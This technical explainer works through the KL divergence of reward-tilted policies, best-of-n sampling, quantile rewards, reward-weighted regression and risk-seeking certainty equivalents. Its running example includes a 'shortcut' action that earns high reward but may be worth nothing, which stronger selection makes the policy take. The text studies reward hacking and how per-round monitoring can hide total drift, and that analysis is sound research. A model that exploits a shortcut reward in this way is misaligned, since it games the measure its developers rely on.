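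The divergence at a given temperature depends on how often each reward occurs under the base policy. An action's likelihood ratio, exp(r/β)/Z, depends on the action only through its reward, and Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) point out in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* that Z is itself an average over rewards. A histogram of the base policy's rewards is therefore enough to calculate the divergence at any temperature.

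### The weak-selection rule

For mild temperatures, one number from that histogram is enough. The previous section showed that the divergence grows at the rate λ Var(r) as the inverse temperature λ rises, where the variance is that of the reward under the tilted policy. The divergence is zero at λ = 0, so adding up the growth gives

KL(πβ || π0) = ∫ t Var_t(r) dt, with t running from 0 to 1/β,

where Var_t(r) is the variance at inverse temperature t. Under a mild tilt the variance stays close to its value under the base policy, σ². Treating it as constant leaves the integral of t, which is 1/(2β²), so

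KL(πβ || π0) ≈ σ²/(2β²).

By this rule, a temperature equal to the standard deviation of the reward applies half a nat, and halving the temperature quadruples the divergence. In the four-action case σ² is 0.70, and the rule does as follows:

| Temperature β | Exact KL (nats) | Exact KL (bits) | Rule (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.025 | 0.036 | 0.022 |
| 2 | 0.115 | 0.17 | 0.088 |
| 1 | 0.595 | 0.86 | 0.351 |
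| 0.5 | 2.87 | 4.14 | 1.40 |
| 0.25 | 4.55 | 6.56 | 5.61 |

From β = 4 to β = 0.5 the rule underestimates the divergence, by half at β = 0.5, because the variance does not stay at 0.70. The demonstrators take D only once in a hundred times, so its reward of 4 adds little to the base policy's variance. Tilting makes D more common, which raises the variance to 1.48 at β = 1. For any reward with a long upper tail, the variance rises at first as β falls.

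At β = 0.25 the rule overestimates the divergence. The tilted policy does D almost every time, so the variance is close to zero and the divergence has nearly stopped growing. The rule's estimate keeps growing, and at 5.61 nats it is more than any temperature can produce in this example.

Expanding log Z in powers of 1/β gives a correction for skewed rewards, κ3/(3β³), where κ3 is the average cubed deviation from the mean reward, about 0.57 here. At β = 1, the correction raises the estimate from 0.351 to 0.541 nats, much closer to the true 0.595. At β = 0.5, the corrected estimate of 2.93 is close to the true value only by coincidence, because adding the next term in the series raises it to 3.58.

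The same expansion has the same problem in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026), which considers a cautious training method that lowers an answer's score when a group of reward models disagree about it. Subtracting the variance divided by 2β is exact if the disagreement is Gaussian, and accurate for other distributions when β is large. When β is small, the reduced score can fall below the lowest score any model gave.

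### Four reward shapes

Some reward distributions allow an exact answer at every temperature, and they differ enormously.

If the base policy's rewards are Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², then log Z is μ/β + σ²/(2β²). Tilting moves the mean to μ + σ²/β and leaves the variance alone. The identity from the previous section then gives

KL(πβ || π0) = (μ + σ²/β)/β − μ/β − σ²/(2β²) = σ²/(2β²).

The weak-selection rule is exact in this case because the variance does not change. At β = σ/2, the divergence is 2 nats and the mean reward rises by two standard deviations. At β = σ/10, the formula gives 50 nats and a rise of ten standard deviations, far beyond anything in a real dataset. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that estimating Z at that temperature would take about 10^40 samples.

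For a pass-or-fail reward with base pass rate p, Z is 1 − p + p exp(1/β), and the tilted policy passes at the rate s = p exp(1/β)/Z. The divergence is

KL(πβ || π0) = s log(s/p) + (1 − s) log((1 − s)/(1 − p)).

The KL divergence cannot exceed log(1/p), where p is the base pass rate; this is its value when the tilted policy always passes. If passes are rare, the weak-selection rule can give values that are far too low or far too high. With a base pass rate of 1%, the tilted policy passes about half the time near β = 0.22, and its divergence is about 1.6 nats, but the rule gives 0.10. At β = 0.01, the divergence is 4.61 nats and the rule gives 49.5.

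Rewards spread uniformly between 0 and 1 have Z = β(exp(1/β) − 1), and the tilted mean is 1/(1 − exp(−1/β)) − β. At low temperatures exp(−1/β) is negligible. The mean is then close to 1 − β, and the divergence is close to

log(1/β) − 1.

The KL divergence is 1.30 nats at β = 0.1 and 3.61 at β = 0.01, so each tenfold cut in temperature adds only 2.3 nats. The weak-selection rule would give 4.2 and 417. The growth is slow because, at low temperature, the tilted policy mostly samples rewards within a few multiples of β from the top. The base policy samples those rewards with probability roughly β, and raising that probability to near 1 takes roughly log(1/β) nats.

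With an exponential tail of mean τ, the tilted policy exists only for β above τ, and its divergence there is

KL(πβ || π0) = τ/(β − τ) − log(β/(β − τ)).

The divergence is 0.31 nats at β = 2τ, 7.6 at 1.1τ and 95 at 1.01τ, and it grows without limit as β falls to τ. The weak-selection estimate misses this growth, staying below half a nat throughout. A developer lowering the temperature in small steps would see modest changes at first, then a completely different policy after lowering it only a few per cent more.

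The next table puts the four shapes on a common scale by measuring β in standard deviations of the base policy's reward. Each entry is the divergence in nats, with bits in brackets.

| β/σ | Gaussian | Uniform | Pass rate 1% | Exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.03 (0.05) | 0.03 (0.04) | 0.17 (0.25) | 0.05 (0.07) |
| 2 | 0.13 (0.18) | 0.12 (0.17) | 2.12 (3.06) | 0.31 (0.44) |
| 1 | 0.50 (0.72) | 0.39 (0.56) | 4.56 (6.58) | No policy |
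| 0.5 | 2.00 (2.89) | 0.94 (1.36) | 4.61 (6.64) | No policy |
| 0.25 | 8.00 (11.5) | 1.63 (2.35) | 4.61 (6.64) | No policy |
| 0.1 | 50.0 (72.1) | 2.55 (3.67) | 4.61 (6.64) | No policy |

Dividing rewards by their standard deviation, much as Wang and colleagues rescaled their racing scores, makes a given β produce nearly the same divergence for the Gaussian and uniform rewards, as long as β is at least one standard deviation. But the rare-pass reward's divergence is 17 times the Gaussian's at β = 2σ and about one eleventh of the Gaussian's at β = σ/10.

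### Turning rewards into quantiles

Another approach is to replace the rewards with ones whose distribution is known in advance. Matrenok and colleagues do this when fine-tuning language models. For each prompt, the starting model generates reference answers, and a reward function scores them. The method then replaces each training answer's reward with its quantile, the share of reference answers that score no higher. If ties are rare, the quantiles of the starting model's answers are uniform between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the original rewards.

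Z is then β(exp(1/β) − 1) for every prompt. Knowing Z is useful in practice because the method trains by regression, adjusting the model until the log likelihood ratio of each answer matches quantile/β − log Z. This procedure differs from weighted imitation but aims at the same tilted policy. Knowing Z also determines the divergence, so with quantiles a given β applies the same number of nats to every prompt. With raw rewards, it applies many nats to prompts where the answers' scores vary a lot and almost none where they are all similar.

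Under the formula, an answer becomes more probable only if its quantile exceeds β log Z. This threshold is about 0.77 at β = 0.1, 0.95 at β = 0.01 and 0.99 at β = 0.001, so training raises the probability of roughly the top 23%, 5% and 1% of the starting model's answers and lowers that of the rest. The corresponding KL divergences are 1.30, 3.61 and 5.91 nats.

Matrenok and colleagues got their best chat results at β = 0.0003, which corresponds to a target of 7.1 nats, though the trained models may be some way from that target. The experiments used between 1 and 20 reference answers per prompt, and a quantile estimated from a single answer can only be 0 or 1. Models trained at such low temperatures also tended to improve rapidly and then degrade sharply. On a coding task, the method raised the average share of tests passed from 20.9% to 32.7%, compared with 30.2% for DPO, a widely used method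 that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Plain imitation of the correct solutions scored 18.8%, slightly below the starting model.

Quantiles discard the distances between rewards, which is sometimes an advantage. In the four-action case, the quantiles of A, B, C and D are 0.50, 0.80, 0.99 and 1, so D's lead over C shrinks from 2 points of reward to 0.01. (With only four values, the quantiles are far from uniform, so one has to calculate Z from the probabilities.) Tilting by these quantiles at β = 0.1 gives a divergence of 0.98 nats, and the policy cheats 4% of the time. Tilting by the raw rewards at β = 1 gives only 0.595 nats, but the policy cheats 17% of the time. But below about β = 0.0034, the quantile-tilted policy prefers D to C as well.

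### The ceiling

The reward–divergence curve in the previous section ended at log(1/P) nats, where P is the base policy's probability of getting the highest reward, M. No temperature can take a tilted policy past this point. Z is at least P exp(M/β), because the best actions alone contribute that much, and the expected reward is at most M. Putting both into the identity gives

KL(πβ || π0) ≤ M/β − log P − M/β = log(1/P).

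In the four-action case, the policy at β = 0.25 is already within 0.06 nats of the 4.61-nat ceiling. How close a policy is to its ceiling depends mostly on the gap between the best and second-best rewards, divided by β.

The ceiling is lower when the best outcome is common, so a temperature can apply many nats only when the best actions are rare. If the demonstrators pass 90% of the time, no temperature can apply more than 0.11 nats, because even the lowest β only removes the failures.

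The size of a dataset also limits selection. Among N recorded demonstrations, the highest-scoring demonstration makes up at least 1/N of the data, so reweighting can move the data at most log N nats from the unweighted data. This limit is 4.61 nats for a hundred demonstrations and 13.8 for a million. The 50 nats that the Gaussian formula gives at β = σ/10 would require more than 10^21 demonstrations.

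The ceiling applies to tilted policies, not to every policy that maximises reward. If several actions tie for the best reward, a policy that always picks the rarest one diverges from the base policy by more than the ceiling, because it changes the odds between equally good actions.

### Reward gained per nat

Filtering and best-of-n sampling also select for reward, and counting nats makes it possible to compare them with tilting at equal divergence.

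A hard filter that keeps the top fraction q of the demonstrations makes each survivor 1/q times as common as before, so the log likelihood ratio is log(1/q) for everything the new policy does, and the divergence is

KL = log(1/q).

Keeping the top 13.5% therefore costs 2 nats. The formula requires that no group of tied rewards straddle the cut-off.

For best-of-n, let t be the quantile of the winning reward. The chance that all n draws fall below t is t^n, so the winner's quantile has density n t^(n−1), compared with a density of 1 for a single draw. The average of log t for the winner is −1/n, so the average log likelihood ratio is

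KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Mroueh (2024) proves in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that the KL divergence between best-of-n sampling and the base policy equals log n − (n − 1)/n when the reward has a continuous, strictly increasing distribution function and no two outputs share a reward. For n = 19, the divergence is almost exactly 2 nats.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula, which many papers had treated as always exact, is only an upper bound when outputs are discrete. In the paper's example, there are two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when the n draws are unlikely to repeat an output, and its error is at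 most 2n(n − 1) times the probability of the most likely output. Long answers from a language model often meet this condition, but short ones may not. In the four-action case, the true divergence of best-of-19 is 1.63 nats. At n = 1,000 the formula gives 5.9 nats, well above the 4.61-nat ceiling.

The next table compares the three methods on a Gaussian reward. It gives the rise in mean reward, in standard deviations, when all three have the same divergence as best-of-n with n = 4, 19 and 100.

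| Divergence (nats) | Tilted policy | Best-of-n | Hard filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 1.13 | 1.03 (n = 4) | 0.75 (top 53%) |
| 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.84 (n = 19) | 1.61 (top 13.5%) |
| 3.62 | 2.69 | 2.51 (n = 100) | 2.31 (top 2.7%) |

The tilted policy necessarily has the largest gain. The filter has the smallest because it gives every demonstration above the cut-off the same weight and those below it none. With best-of-n, the likelihood ratio rises smoothly with rank, and the policy achieves over 90% of the tilted policy's gain at each of these budgets.

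Best-of-n is an exponential tilt of a different reward, the logarithm of the quantile t. The exponential weight for this reward is exp(log t/β), or t^(1/β), which has the same shape as the density of the best of n draws when n = 1/β + 1. Matrenok and colleagues take this connection from earlier work on best-of-n. Best-of-n is therefore the most efficient way to raise the average log quantile, but it is somewhat less efficient at raising a Gaussian reward because it does not account for how far apart the scores are.

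If only rank matters, best-of-n loses almost nothing relative to the exact tilt. Beirami and colleagues show that a best-of-n answer beats a fresh answer from the base policy at most n/(n + 1) of the time, which is 95% for n = 19. At 2 nats, the exact tilt of a uniform reward also has a mean quantile of 0.95, while the hard filter reaches 0.93.

Could a cleverer method beat the tilted policy's two standard deviations at 2 nats? For a Gaussian reward, no. The previous section's lower bound on divergence, rearranged, says that no policy can have a mean reward above β KL + β log Z for any β. With a Gaussian reward this limits the gain over the base policy to β KL + σ²/(2β), and choosing the β that makes this smallest leaves

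gain ≤ σ √(2 KL).

Mroueh proves the same limit for any reward whose tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with variance σ², and notes that no algorithm can exceed it. For rewards within a range of width W, *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* limits the gain to W √(KL/2). This is a weak guarantee, since the limit already equals the whole range at 2 nats.

Heavier tails permit more reward per nat. Mroueh's bound for tails between Gaussian and exponential adds a term proportional to the divergence itself. With an exponential tail, tilting by 2 nats raises the mean by about 3.5 standard deviations, compared with a bound of 4. Mroueh mentions starting from a base policy whose rewards have heavier tails as a way past the square-root limit, but this would also bring the developer closer to the temperatures at which the tilted policy stops existing.

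Best-of-n often does better in practice than the theory suggests it should. Beirami and colleagues cite several experiments in which it achieved a higher win rate for a given divergence than reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, even though the tilted policy is the exact solution to that penalised objective. This can happen because best-of-n samples exactly from the policy it defines, while a trained network may fall well short of its target policy, with some of its divergence coming from changes that don't increase reward.

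Soft best-of-n needs no training. It draws n answers and picks one at random with probabilities proportional to exp(r/β). Phan and colleagues prove that, for any n, its divergence from the base policy is at most that of the exact tilt at the same temperature. Its policy approaches the tilted one as n grows, but when n is small, its divergence can be considerably lower than the exact tilt's.

Getting more reward per nat is an advantage only if the reward is correct. In the four-action case, best-of-19 has a KL divergence of 1.63 nats and a mean reward of 2.33, while a tilted policy with the same divergence has a mean reward of 2.60. Most of the difference comes from the shortcut, D, which the tilted policy takes 42% of the time and best-of-19 takes 17% of the time, because best-of-19 can choose D only when at least one of its nineteen draws is D. If D is worth nothing, the average true value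 is 1.64 for best-of-19 and 0.92 for the tilted policy.

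## Reward-weighted regression

Reward-weighted regression (RWR) fits a policy to recorded actions, giving more weight to those with higher rewards. Tilting the policy directly would mean multiplying every action's probability by exp(reward/β). With four actions, this is simple arithmetic, but a robot's policy maps sensor readings to motor commands, and nobody can list every command. RWR usually runs in rounds, and each newly fitted policy's actions serve as the demonstrations for the next fit.

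The idea goes back to Hinton's relative payoff procedure of 1989, a learning rule that can change the parameters a great deal at once instead of following the reward gradient in small steps. In *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*, Dayan and Hinton (1997) gave conditions under which the procedure always increases the mean return. Their proof relates it to expectation-maximization (EM), a statistical method that alternates between weighting the data (the E-step) and refitting a model to the weighted data (the M-step).

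*Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control* (Peters and Schaal, 2007) applies reward-weighted regression to robot arms. In operational space control, the task specifies how the hand should move, but the controller must command the joints. The standard formulas need an accurate model of the arm's mechanics, and small errors in the model can make the arm unstable. Learning from examples avoids the need for a model, but an arm with more joints than the task requires can produce the same hand movement in infinitely many ways. To select among them, the reward penalises commands that differ from a default, such as a gentle pull towards a rest posture.

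### One round of the algorithm

The EM argument treats rewards as if they were unnormalised probabilities, so they have to be positive. Peters and Schaal therefore replace each reward r with a transformed reward u(r), which is never negative. For recorded states s_i and actions a_i, the quantity to maximise is

J = Σ π(a_i|s_i) u(r_i).

Take any positive weights q_i that sum to one, and multiply and divide each term by its q_i. Jensen's inequality says that the logarithm of a weighted average is at least the weighted average of the logarithms, so

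log J ≥ Σ q_i log( π(a_i|s_i) u(r_i) / q_i ).

The E-step makes the two sides equal by setting the weights q_i proportional to π(a_i|s_i) u(r_i) under the current policy, because the fraction is then the same for every i. If the current policy generated the data, its more likely actions already appear more often, so the weights reduce to u(r_i) divided by the sum of all the u's.

The M-step holds these weights fixed and updates the policy. Only the term Σ q_i log π(a_i|s_i) in the bound depends on the policy, so the M-step is weighted maximum likelihood. Since log J equalled the bound before this step, log J rises by at least as much as the bound does.

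Peters and Schaal use a Gaussian policy whose mean is a linear function of features of the state. Weighted maximum likelihood then becomes weighted least squares, with the solution

θ = (ΦᵀWΦ)⁻¹ ΦᵀWY,

where θ holds the coefficients, each row of Φ holds the features of one recorded state, Y holds the actions, and W is a diagonal matrix of the weights. The policy's noise variance becomes the weighted squared distance between the recorded actions and the new mean. There is no learning rate to tune.

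### The sign and the moving temperature

The transformation printed in the paper is u(r) = τ exp(−τr), for r > 0. This decreases as r increases, so it would give the worst actions the most weight if r were a reward, but it makes sense if r is a cost. The paper defines its reward as a negative cost, and its one-dimensional demonstration applies exp(−τ × cost). *Learning to Control in Operational Space* (Peters and Schaal, 2008), a longer follow-up, writes the control problem as minimising a cost from the start.

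If reward is minus cost, the weight is τ exp(τ × reward). Normalising the weights cancels the leading τ, so this is exponential reward weighting with inverse temperature τ = 1/β.

The algorithm also updates τ after each round, by maximising the weighted average of log u. For a cost c, log u is log τ − τc, and the maximum is at

τ = 1 / (weighted mean cost).

Without the factor τ in front of the exponential, the update would maximise −τc and push τ to zero. With it, the new temperature β = 1/τ is the weighted mean cost.

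Suppose the recorded actions are 0, 1 and 2, with costs of 2, 1 and 0, and the policy is a single Gaussian with no features. At τ = 1 the normalised weights are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. The mean action moves from 1 to 1.58, and the variance falls from 0.67 to 0.42. The weighted mean cost is also about 0.42, and this becomes the temperature for the next round.

As the policy improves, its costs fall and the temperature β falls with them. In the four-action case, with the cost defined as 4 minus the reward and the tilted policy fitted exactly in every round, β starts at the demonstrators' mean cost of 3.28 and then falls to 3.04, 2.70, 2.22, 1.48 and 0.55. After six rounds the policy takes the shortcut D more than 99% of the time, compared with about 61% if β had stayed at 3.28.

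The update also depends on the zero point of the costs. Adding 10 to every cost does not change the weights at a given τ, but in the three-action calculation it would set the next temperature to 10.42 instead of 0.42, and selection would almost stop.

Peters and Schaal compared a fixed and an adaptive τ for learning the best linear policy on a problem with a one-dimensional state and action. The adaptive version converged four times faster and was better at avoiding local minima. This was a single small demonstration, but one would expect a temperature that keeps falling to speed up convergence somewhat.

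### The robot arms

The main experiments used two simulated arms, a planar arm with three joints and a model of the seven-joint SARCOS master arm. Learning on each arm began with what the paper calls "motor babbling", random movements between joint positions, which supplied data for an initial policy. The learner then controlled the arm itself, with random noise in the motor commands to vary the actions that were weighted by reward.

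After about two hours of real-time training, the three-joint arm traced a figure of eight accurately, with motor commands almost identical to the analytically optimal ones. After about six hours, the seven-joint arm followed its target nearly as well, but its commands were further from the optimum, which Peters and Schaal attribute to the larger space it had to learn. Work on the physical SARCOS arm was still in progress. The 2008 follow-up added results on a real Mitsubishi PA-10 arm for a related task in which the controller chooses joint velocities.

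These experiments showed that the method could learn useful controllers, but they did not measure how far the controllers had moved from the babbling they started with.

### Why the weighted fit is the tilted policy

An earlier section counted weighted demonstrations as if they were copies to show that weighted maximum likelihood reproduces πβ in the four-action case. The general proof is short. With unlimited demonstrations from π0, the average weighted log probability that a policy π gives to the recorded actions is

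L(π) = Σ π0(a) exp(r(a)/β) log π(a).

By the definition of the tilted policy, π0(a) exp(r(a)/β) equals Z × πβ(a), so

L(π) = Z Σ πβ(a) log π(a).

Adding and subtracting log πβ(a) inside the sum gives

L(π) = Z Σ πβ(a) log πβ(a) − Z KL(πβ || π).

The first term does not depend on π, and Z is positive, so maximising L is the same as minimising KL(πβ || π). This divergence reaches its minimum of zero only at π = πβ, so a policy flexible enough to represent πβ will match it exactly.

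The training loss, −L/Z, equals KL(πβ || π) plus the entropy of πβ, a measure of its randomness. In the four-action case at β = 1, a perfect fit therefore has a loss of about 1.30 nats, even though its divergence is zero.

The result also holds for models trained without log probabilities. Fan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Online Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning of Flow Matching with Wasserstein Regularization*, study image generators that learn a velocity field that carries random noise to a finished image. Computing the probability of an image takes a lot of computation in these models, so training minimises a squared error in the velocities instead. Fan and colleagues prove that multiplying each image's squared error by a weight again produces the original distribution times the weight, divided by a normalising constant. With exponential weights, this is the tilted distribution.

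### When the policy cannot fit

In practice, a learner can represent only a restricted class of policies, such as Gaussians, which have one peak, or neural networks of finite size. It learns the policy π in that class with the smallest KL(πβ || π), called the projection of πβ onto the class.

The fitting divergence, KL(πβ || fitted policy), measures how far the fitted policy is from its target, πβ. The selection divergence, KL(πβ || π0), measures how far reward weighting moved that target from the demonstrators' policy, π0. Either divergence can be large when the other is small.

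Suppose that in the four-action case the learner has a single output for C and D together, and always divides it between them in the demonstrators' ratio of 19 to 1. The target at β = 1 gives C and D a combined probability of 0.597, and the best fit does the same. But it takes D only 3% of the time, where the target takes it 17% of the time. The selection divergence of the target is 0.595 nats and the fitting divergence is 0.169. The fitted policy is only 0.426 nats from the demonstrators, and its mean reward is 1.50 instead of 1.78. Here the restriction weakened the selection. (The two smaller numbers add up to 0.595 because of the special form of this class, which also contains the base policy. They need not do so in general.)

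A restriction can also move the policy a long way without any selection. Suppose drivers avoid an obstacle straight ahead by steering to −1 or +1 equally often, with a standard deviation of 0.1 around each value. A single Gaussian fitted to their steering without reward weights has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1, so it often drives at the obstacle. The selection divergence is zero and the fitting divergence is about 1.6 nats. Yet the divergence of the fitted policy from the drivers, KL(fitted policy || π0), is about 18 nats, because the Gaussian often steers where the drivers almost never did. Someone who measured only this last divergence would mistake it for the effect of extremely strong selection.

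Peters and Schaal faced the same problem, because the average of two joint commands that both produce a hand movement may not produce that movement. They divided the robot's states into small regions in which averages of valid commands are also valid, and fitted a separate linear controller in each.

When a policy uses the same parameters for many states, improving the fit in one state can worsen it in another. Extending the proof to many states gives a sum of fitting divergences, each weighted by the state's frequency times its partition function. At β = 1, raising every reward in one state by 5 multiplies its weight by exp(5), or about 148, without changing its tilted policy. A flexible policy can still fit all the states, but a restricted one fits low-reward states less accurately to fit high-reward states better.

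In *An operator view of policy gradient methods*, Ghosh, Machado and Le Roux (2020) describe each round as an improvement followed by a projection. They prove that the improvement alone never lowers the expected return if the weight f(R) is positive and increasing. The gain is the covariance between R and f(R), divided by the mean of f(R). For exponential weights in the four-action case at β = 1, the gain is 3.46/3.27 ≈ 1.06 units of reward, as found earlier. The projection can then cancel this gain.

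If the learner already has the best policy in its class, refitting with weights proportional to the return leaves it there, because the return-weighted average of the gradient of log π equals the gradient of expected return, which is zero at that policy. Exponential weights don't guarantee this. The corresponding average is the gradient of expected exp(return/β), which may not be zero at the same policy, so refitting can move the learner to a worse one. Ghosh and colleagues knew of no result guaranteeing that a different kind of projection would fix this.

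In a simulated building with four rooms, where the policy used the same parameters in every state, weighting by a power of the return greater than one sped up early learning but then settled on an inferior policy. Replacing the KL divergence in the projection with a matching alternative led to the best policy, as did gradually reducing the power to one.

### Repeated rounds

With a fixed reward and exact fits, k rounds of exponential reward weighting at temperature β give the same policy as one round at β/k, because the inverse temperatures add. Fan and colleagues prove more generally that, for any weight, N perfect rounds multiply the original distribution by the weight to the power N. If a single image has the highest reward, the generator converges to producing only that image as N grows.

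The nats of the individual rounds fall short of the total, as the earlier two-round example showed. To derive the missing term, let π1 and π2 be the policies after one and two rounds. For any action,

log(π2/π0) = log(π2/π1) + log(π1/π0).

Averaging over the actions of π2 turns the left side into KL(π2 || π0) and the first term on the right into KL(π2 || π1). The last term is not KL(π1 || π0), because that would be an average over the actions of π1. Since log(π1/π0) is r/β − log Z1, where Z1 is the first round's partition function, changing the policy that does the averaging adds (R(π2) − R(π1))/β. Therefore

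KL(π2 || π0) = KL(π2 || π1) + KL(π1 || π0) + (R(π2) − R(π1))/β.

In the two-round example at β = 1, the last term (the cross term) accounts for 1.54 of the 2.87 nats. It arises because the second round favours the same actions that the first round already made more common.

For later rounds the same argument gives a cross term of j/β times the increase in mean reward from round j to round j + 1, since the policy after j rounds is a tilt at β/j. Four rounds at β = 1 go as follows:

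| Round | Share of D | KL from previous round | Running sum | KL from original demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 0.595 | 0.595 | 0.595 |
| 2 | 69% | 0.739 | 1.334 | 2.871 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.213 | 1.547 | 4.251 |
| 4 | 99% | 0.030 | 1.577 | 4.546 |

By the fourth round the policy hardly changes, but its KL divergence from the initial policy is almost at the 4.61-nat maximum. A developer who monitored only the change per round might wrongly conclude that training had changed the policy little overall.

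Splitting the selection into smaller rounds makes the running sum of KL divergences even more misleading. If the rewards are Gaussian with standard deviation σ, one round at β = 5σ produces a KL divergence of 0.02 nats. Ten such rounds sum to 0.2 nats, but the final policy is 2 nats from the original. In general, after k equal rounds on a Gaussian reward, the KL divergence from the original policy is k times the sum over the individual rounds.

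Repeated selection can happen without anyone computing a weight. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analyse image generators that train on users' picks from the output of earlier versions, in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. In their model, a user sees K candidates and chooses one with probability proportional to exp(r), where r measures how much the user likes it. This is the soft best-of-n of the previous section at β = 1. As K grows, one generation of retraining approaches a tilt of the original model at β = 1, and t generations approach a tilt at β = 1/t.

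Selection is weaker with fewer candidates. Ferbach and colleagues show that when users choose among K candidates, no picture can become more than K times as common in one generation, so each generation applies at most log K nats of selection. Midjourney, an image generator, shows its users four candidates, which gives a limit of 1.39 nats. Likelihood ratios multiply across generations, so t generations can apply at most t log K nats.

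Ferbach and colleagues also consider mixing data from the original distribution into every generation, which prevents complete collapse. In the four-action case, suppose half of each round's training data comes from the original demonstrators and half from the latest policy, tilted at β = 1. The share of D then levels off at about 48%, and the divergence from the demonstrators at about 1.5 nats. Without mixing, they would approach 100% and 4.61 nats.

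Fan and colleagues instead add a penalty for distance from the original image model. The KL divergence takes too much computation in these models, so they use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. The penalty keeps the generated images more diverse, but it is not measured in nats.

### What is known about convergence

The rule that k rounds equal one round at β/k assumes that an action's reward stays the same from round to round. When actions have delayed consequences, an action's value depends on what the policy does afterwards, so the weights change between rounds. It was long unclear whether RWR would reach the best policy in this case.

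Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, proved that it does, for weights proportional to the return. Their update is

π_new(a|s) = π_old(a|s) × Q(s,a) / V(s),

where Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the old policy, and V(s) is the old policy's expected return from s. V plays the part of the partition function, since it is the average of Q under the old policy.

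The expected return from a state never falls under this update. It strictly rises in any state where the old policy takes actions of different value, because the average of Q² is then greater than the square of the average of Q. Repeating the update leads to an optimal policy, given the following conditions:

- The states and actions form compact sets, meaning closed and bounded ones, and can be continuous.
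- Rewards are positive and vary continuously, as do the probabilities of moving between states.
- The starting policy gives every action some probability.
- The learner can represent any policy and knows Q and V exactly.

With finitely many states and actions, the shortfall in value shrinks at least geometrically. For example, if two actions have expected returns of 2 and 1, each round doubles the odds in favour of the better one, and the shortfall eventually halves every round. Convergence can be much slower with continuous actions. If the expected return rises evenly from 1 to 2 across the range of actions, the shortfall after n rounds is about 2/n.

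Štrupl and colleagues also ran the update in a four-room grid with a small reward for every step and a large one for reaching the goal. Their curves, each averaged over 100 random starting policies, show smooth convergence to the optimum. They calculated the values from the rules of the grid, so the experiment illustrates the theorem but does not test how well RWR performs with limited data. Practical versions of RWR often use both restricted policies and data from older policies, and the theorem covers neither.

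Linear weights require the reward to have a lower bound, so that adding a constant can make every reward positive. A larger constant weakens selection. In the four-action case, adding 1 gives weights of 1, 2, 3 and 5, and D overtakes C in the sixth round. Adding 100 delays this until round 152. With exponential weights at β = 1, D overtakes C in the second round whatever the constant.

For a fixed reward and a single decision, exponential weights converge to the best actions because β/k goes to zero as the rounds continue. This can fail when the same action can earn different returns on different occasions. Štrupl and colleagues give a two-action example in which exponentiating random returns makes the worse action look better. The example contradicts Peters and Schaal's assumption that a strictly monotonic transformation with a finite integral does not change which policy is optimal.

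## When part of the reward is luck

The tilted policy assumes that each action has a single reward. In practice, the same action can earn different returns on different occasions, because of chance events, other people's behaviour or inconsistent scoring. Reward-weighted regression still weights each demonstration by the return it happened to get. Over many demonstrations of an action a, these weights average to E[exp(R/β) | a], where R is the random return. Weighted maximum likelihood therefore gives

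π(a) = π0(a) × E[exp(R/β) | a] / Z.

This is the base policy tilted at temperature β by the reward

c(a) = β log E[exp(R/β) | a],

which takes the place of the action's expected return.

### The certainty-equivalent reward

Economists call c(a) a certainty equivalent, which *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning with Itakura-Saito Loss* (2025) defines as the guaranteed payment an agent would accept in place of a gamble. Because the exponential curves upwards, c(a) exceeds the expected return whenever the return varies. The same paper compares a sure payment of zero with a coin flip that pays 1 or −1. Both have a mean of zero, but exponential weighting at β = 1 treats the coin flip like a sure payment of 0.43.

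The bonus for variability is roughly half the variance divided by the temperature:

c(a) ≈ E[R | a] + Var(R | a)/(2β).

*Policy stability and ultimate stationarity in discounted risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) uses this expansion to compare lotteries. Like the weak-selection rule, the expansion is reliable only at high temperatures unless the returns are Gaussian. An action whose returns have a standard deviation of 2 gets a bonus of 0.5 at β = 4 and 2 at β = 1.

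Most work on risk puts a minus sign in the exponent, which makes the agent cautious. In *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026), a positive risk parameter means risk aversion and a negative one means risk seeking. Exponential reward weighting corresponds to a parameter of −1/β, so it is risk-seeking at every finite temperature. *Approximation of risk-averse optimal feedback control* (2025) has no minus sign, but it applies the formula to costs, so large losses get extra weight and the controller avoids them. Applied to rewards, the same formula gives extra weight to large wins. As β goes to infinity, c(a) approaches the expected return, and as β goes to zero, it approaches the best return the action can produce.

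### A safe arm and a risky arm

The counterexample by Štrupl and colleagues has two actions, called arms. The safe arm always gives a reward of 1. The risky arm gives 2 with probability 1/3 and 0 otherwise, so its mean reward is 2/3. Each demonstration has a weight of 3 to the power of its reward, which is exponential weighting at β = 1/log 3, or about 0.91.

Every play of the safe arm has weight 3. On the risky arm, a win has weight 9 and a loss has weight 1, for an average of 11/3 (about 3.67). The learner therefore treats the risky arm as if it always gave a reward of 1.18. If the demonstrators used both arms equally, the fitted policy takes the risky arm 3.67/6.67 = 55% of the time, and reward weighting lowers the mean reward from 0.833 to 0.817. Collecting more data would not help.

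The direction of the error depends on the temperature. With x = exp(1/β), the arms have equal average weights when x = (2 + x²)/3, and the only solution at a finite temperature is x = 2, or β ≈ 1.44. The safe arm gains probability at higher temperatures and the risky arm at lower ones. Even at the best temperature, one round of weighting lowers the risky arm's probability only from 50% to 48.5%.

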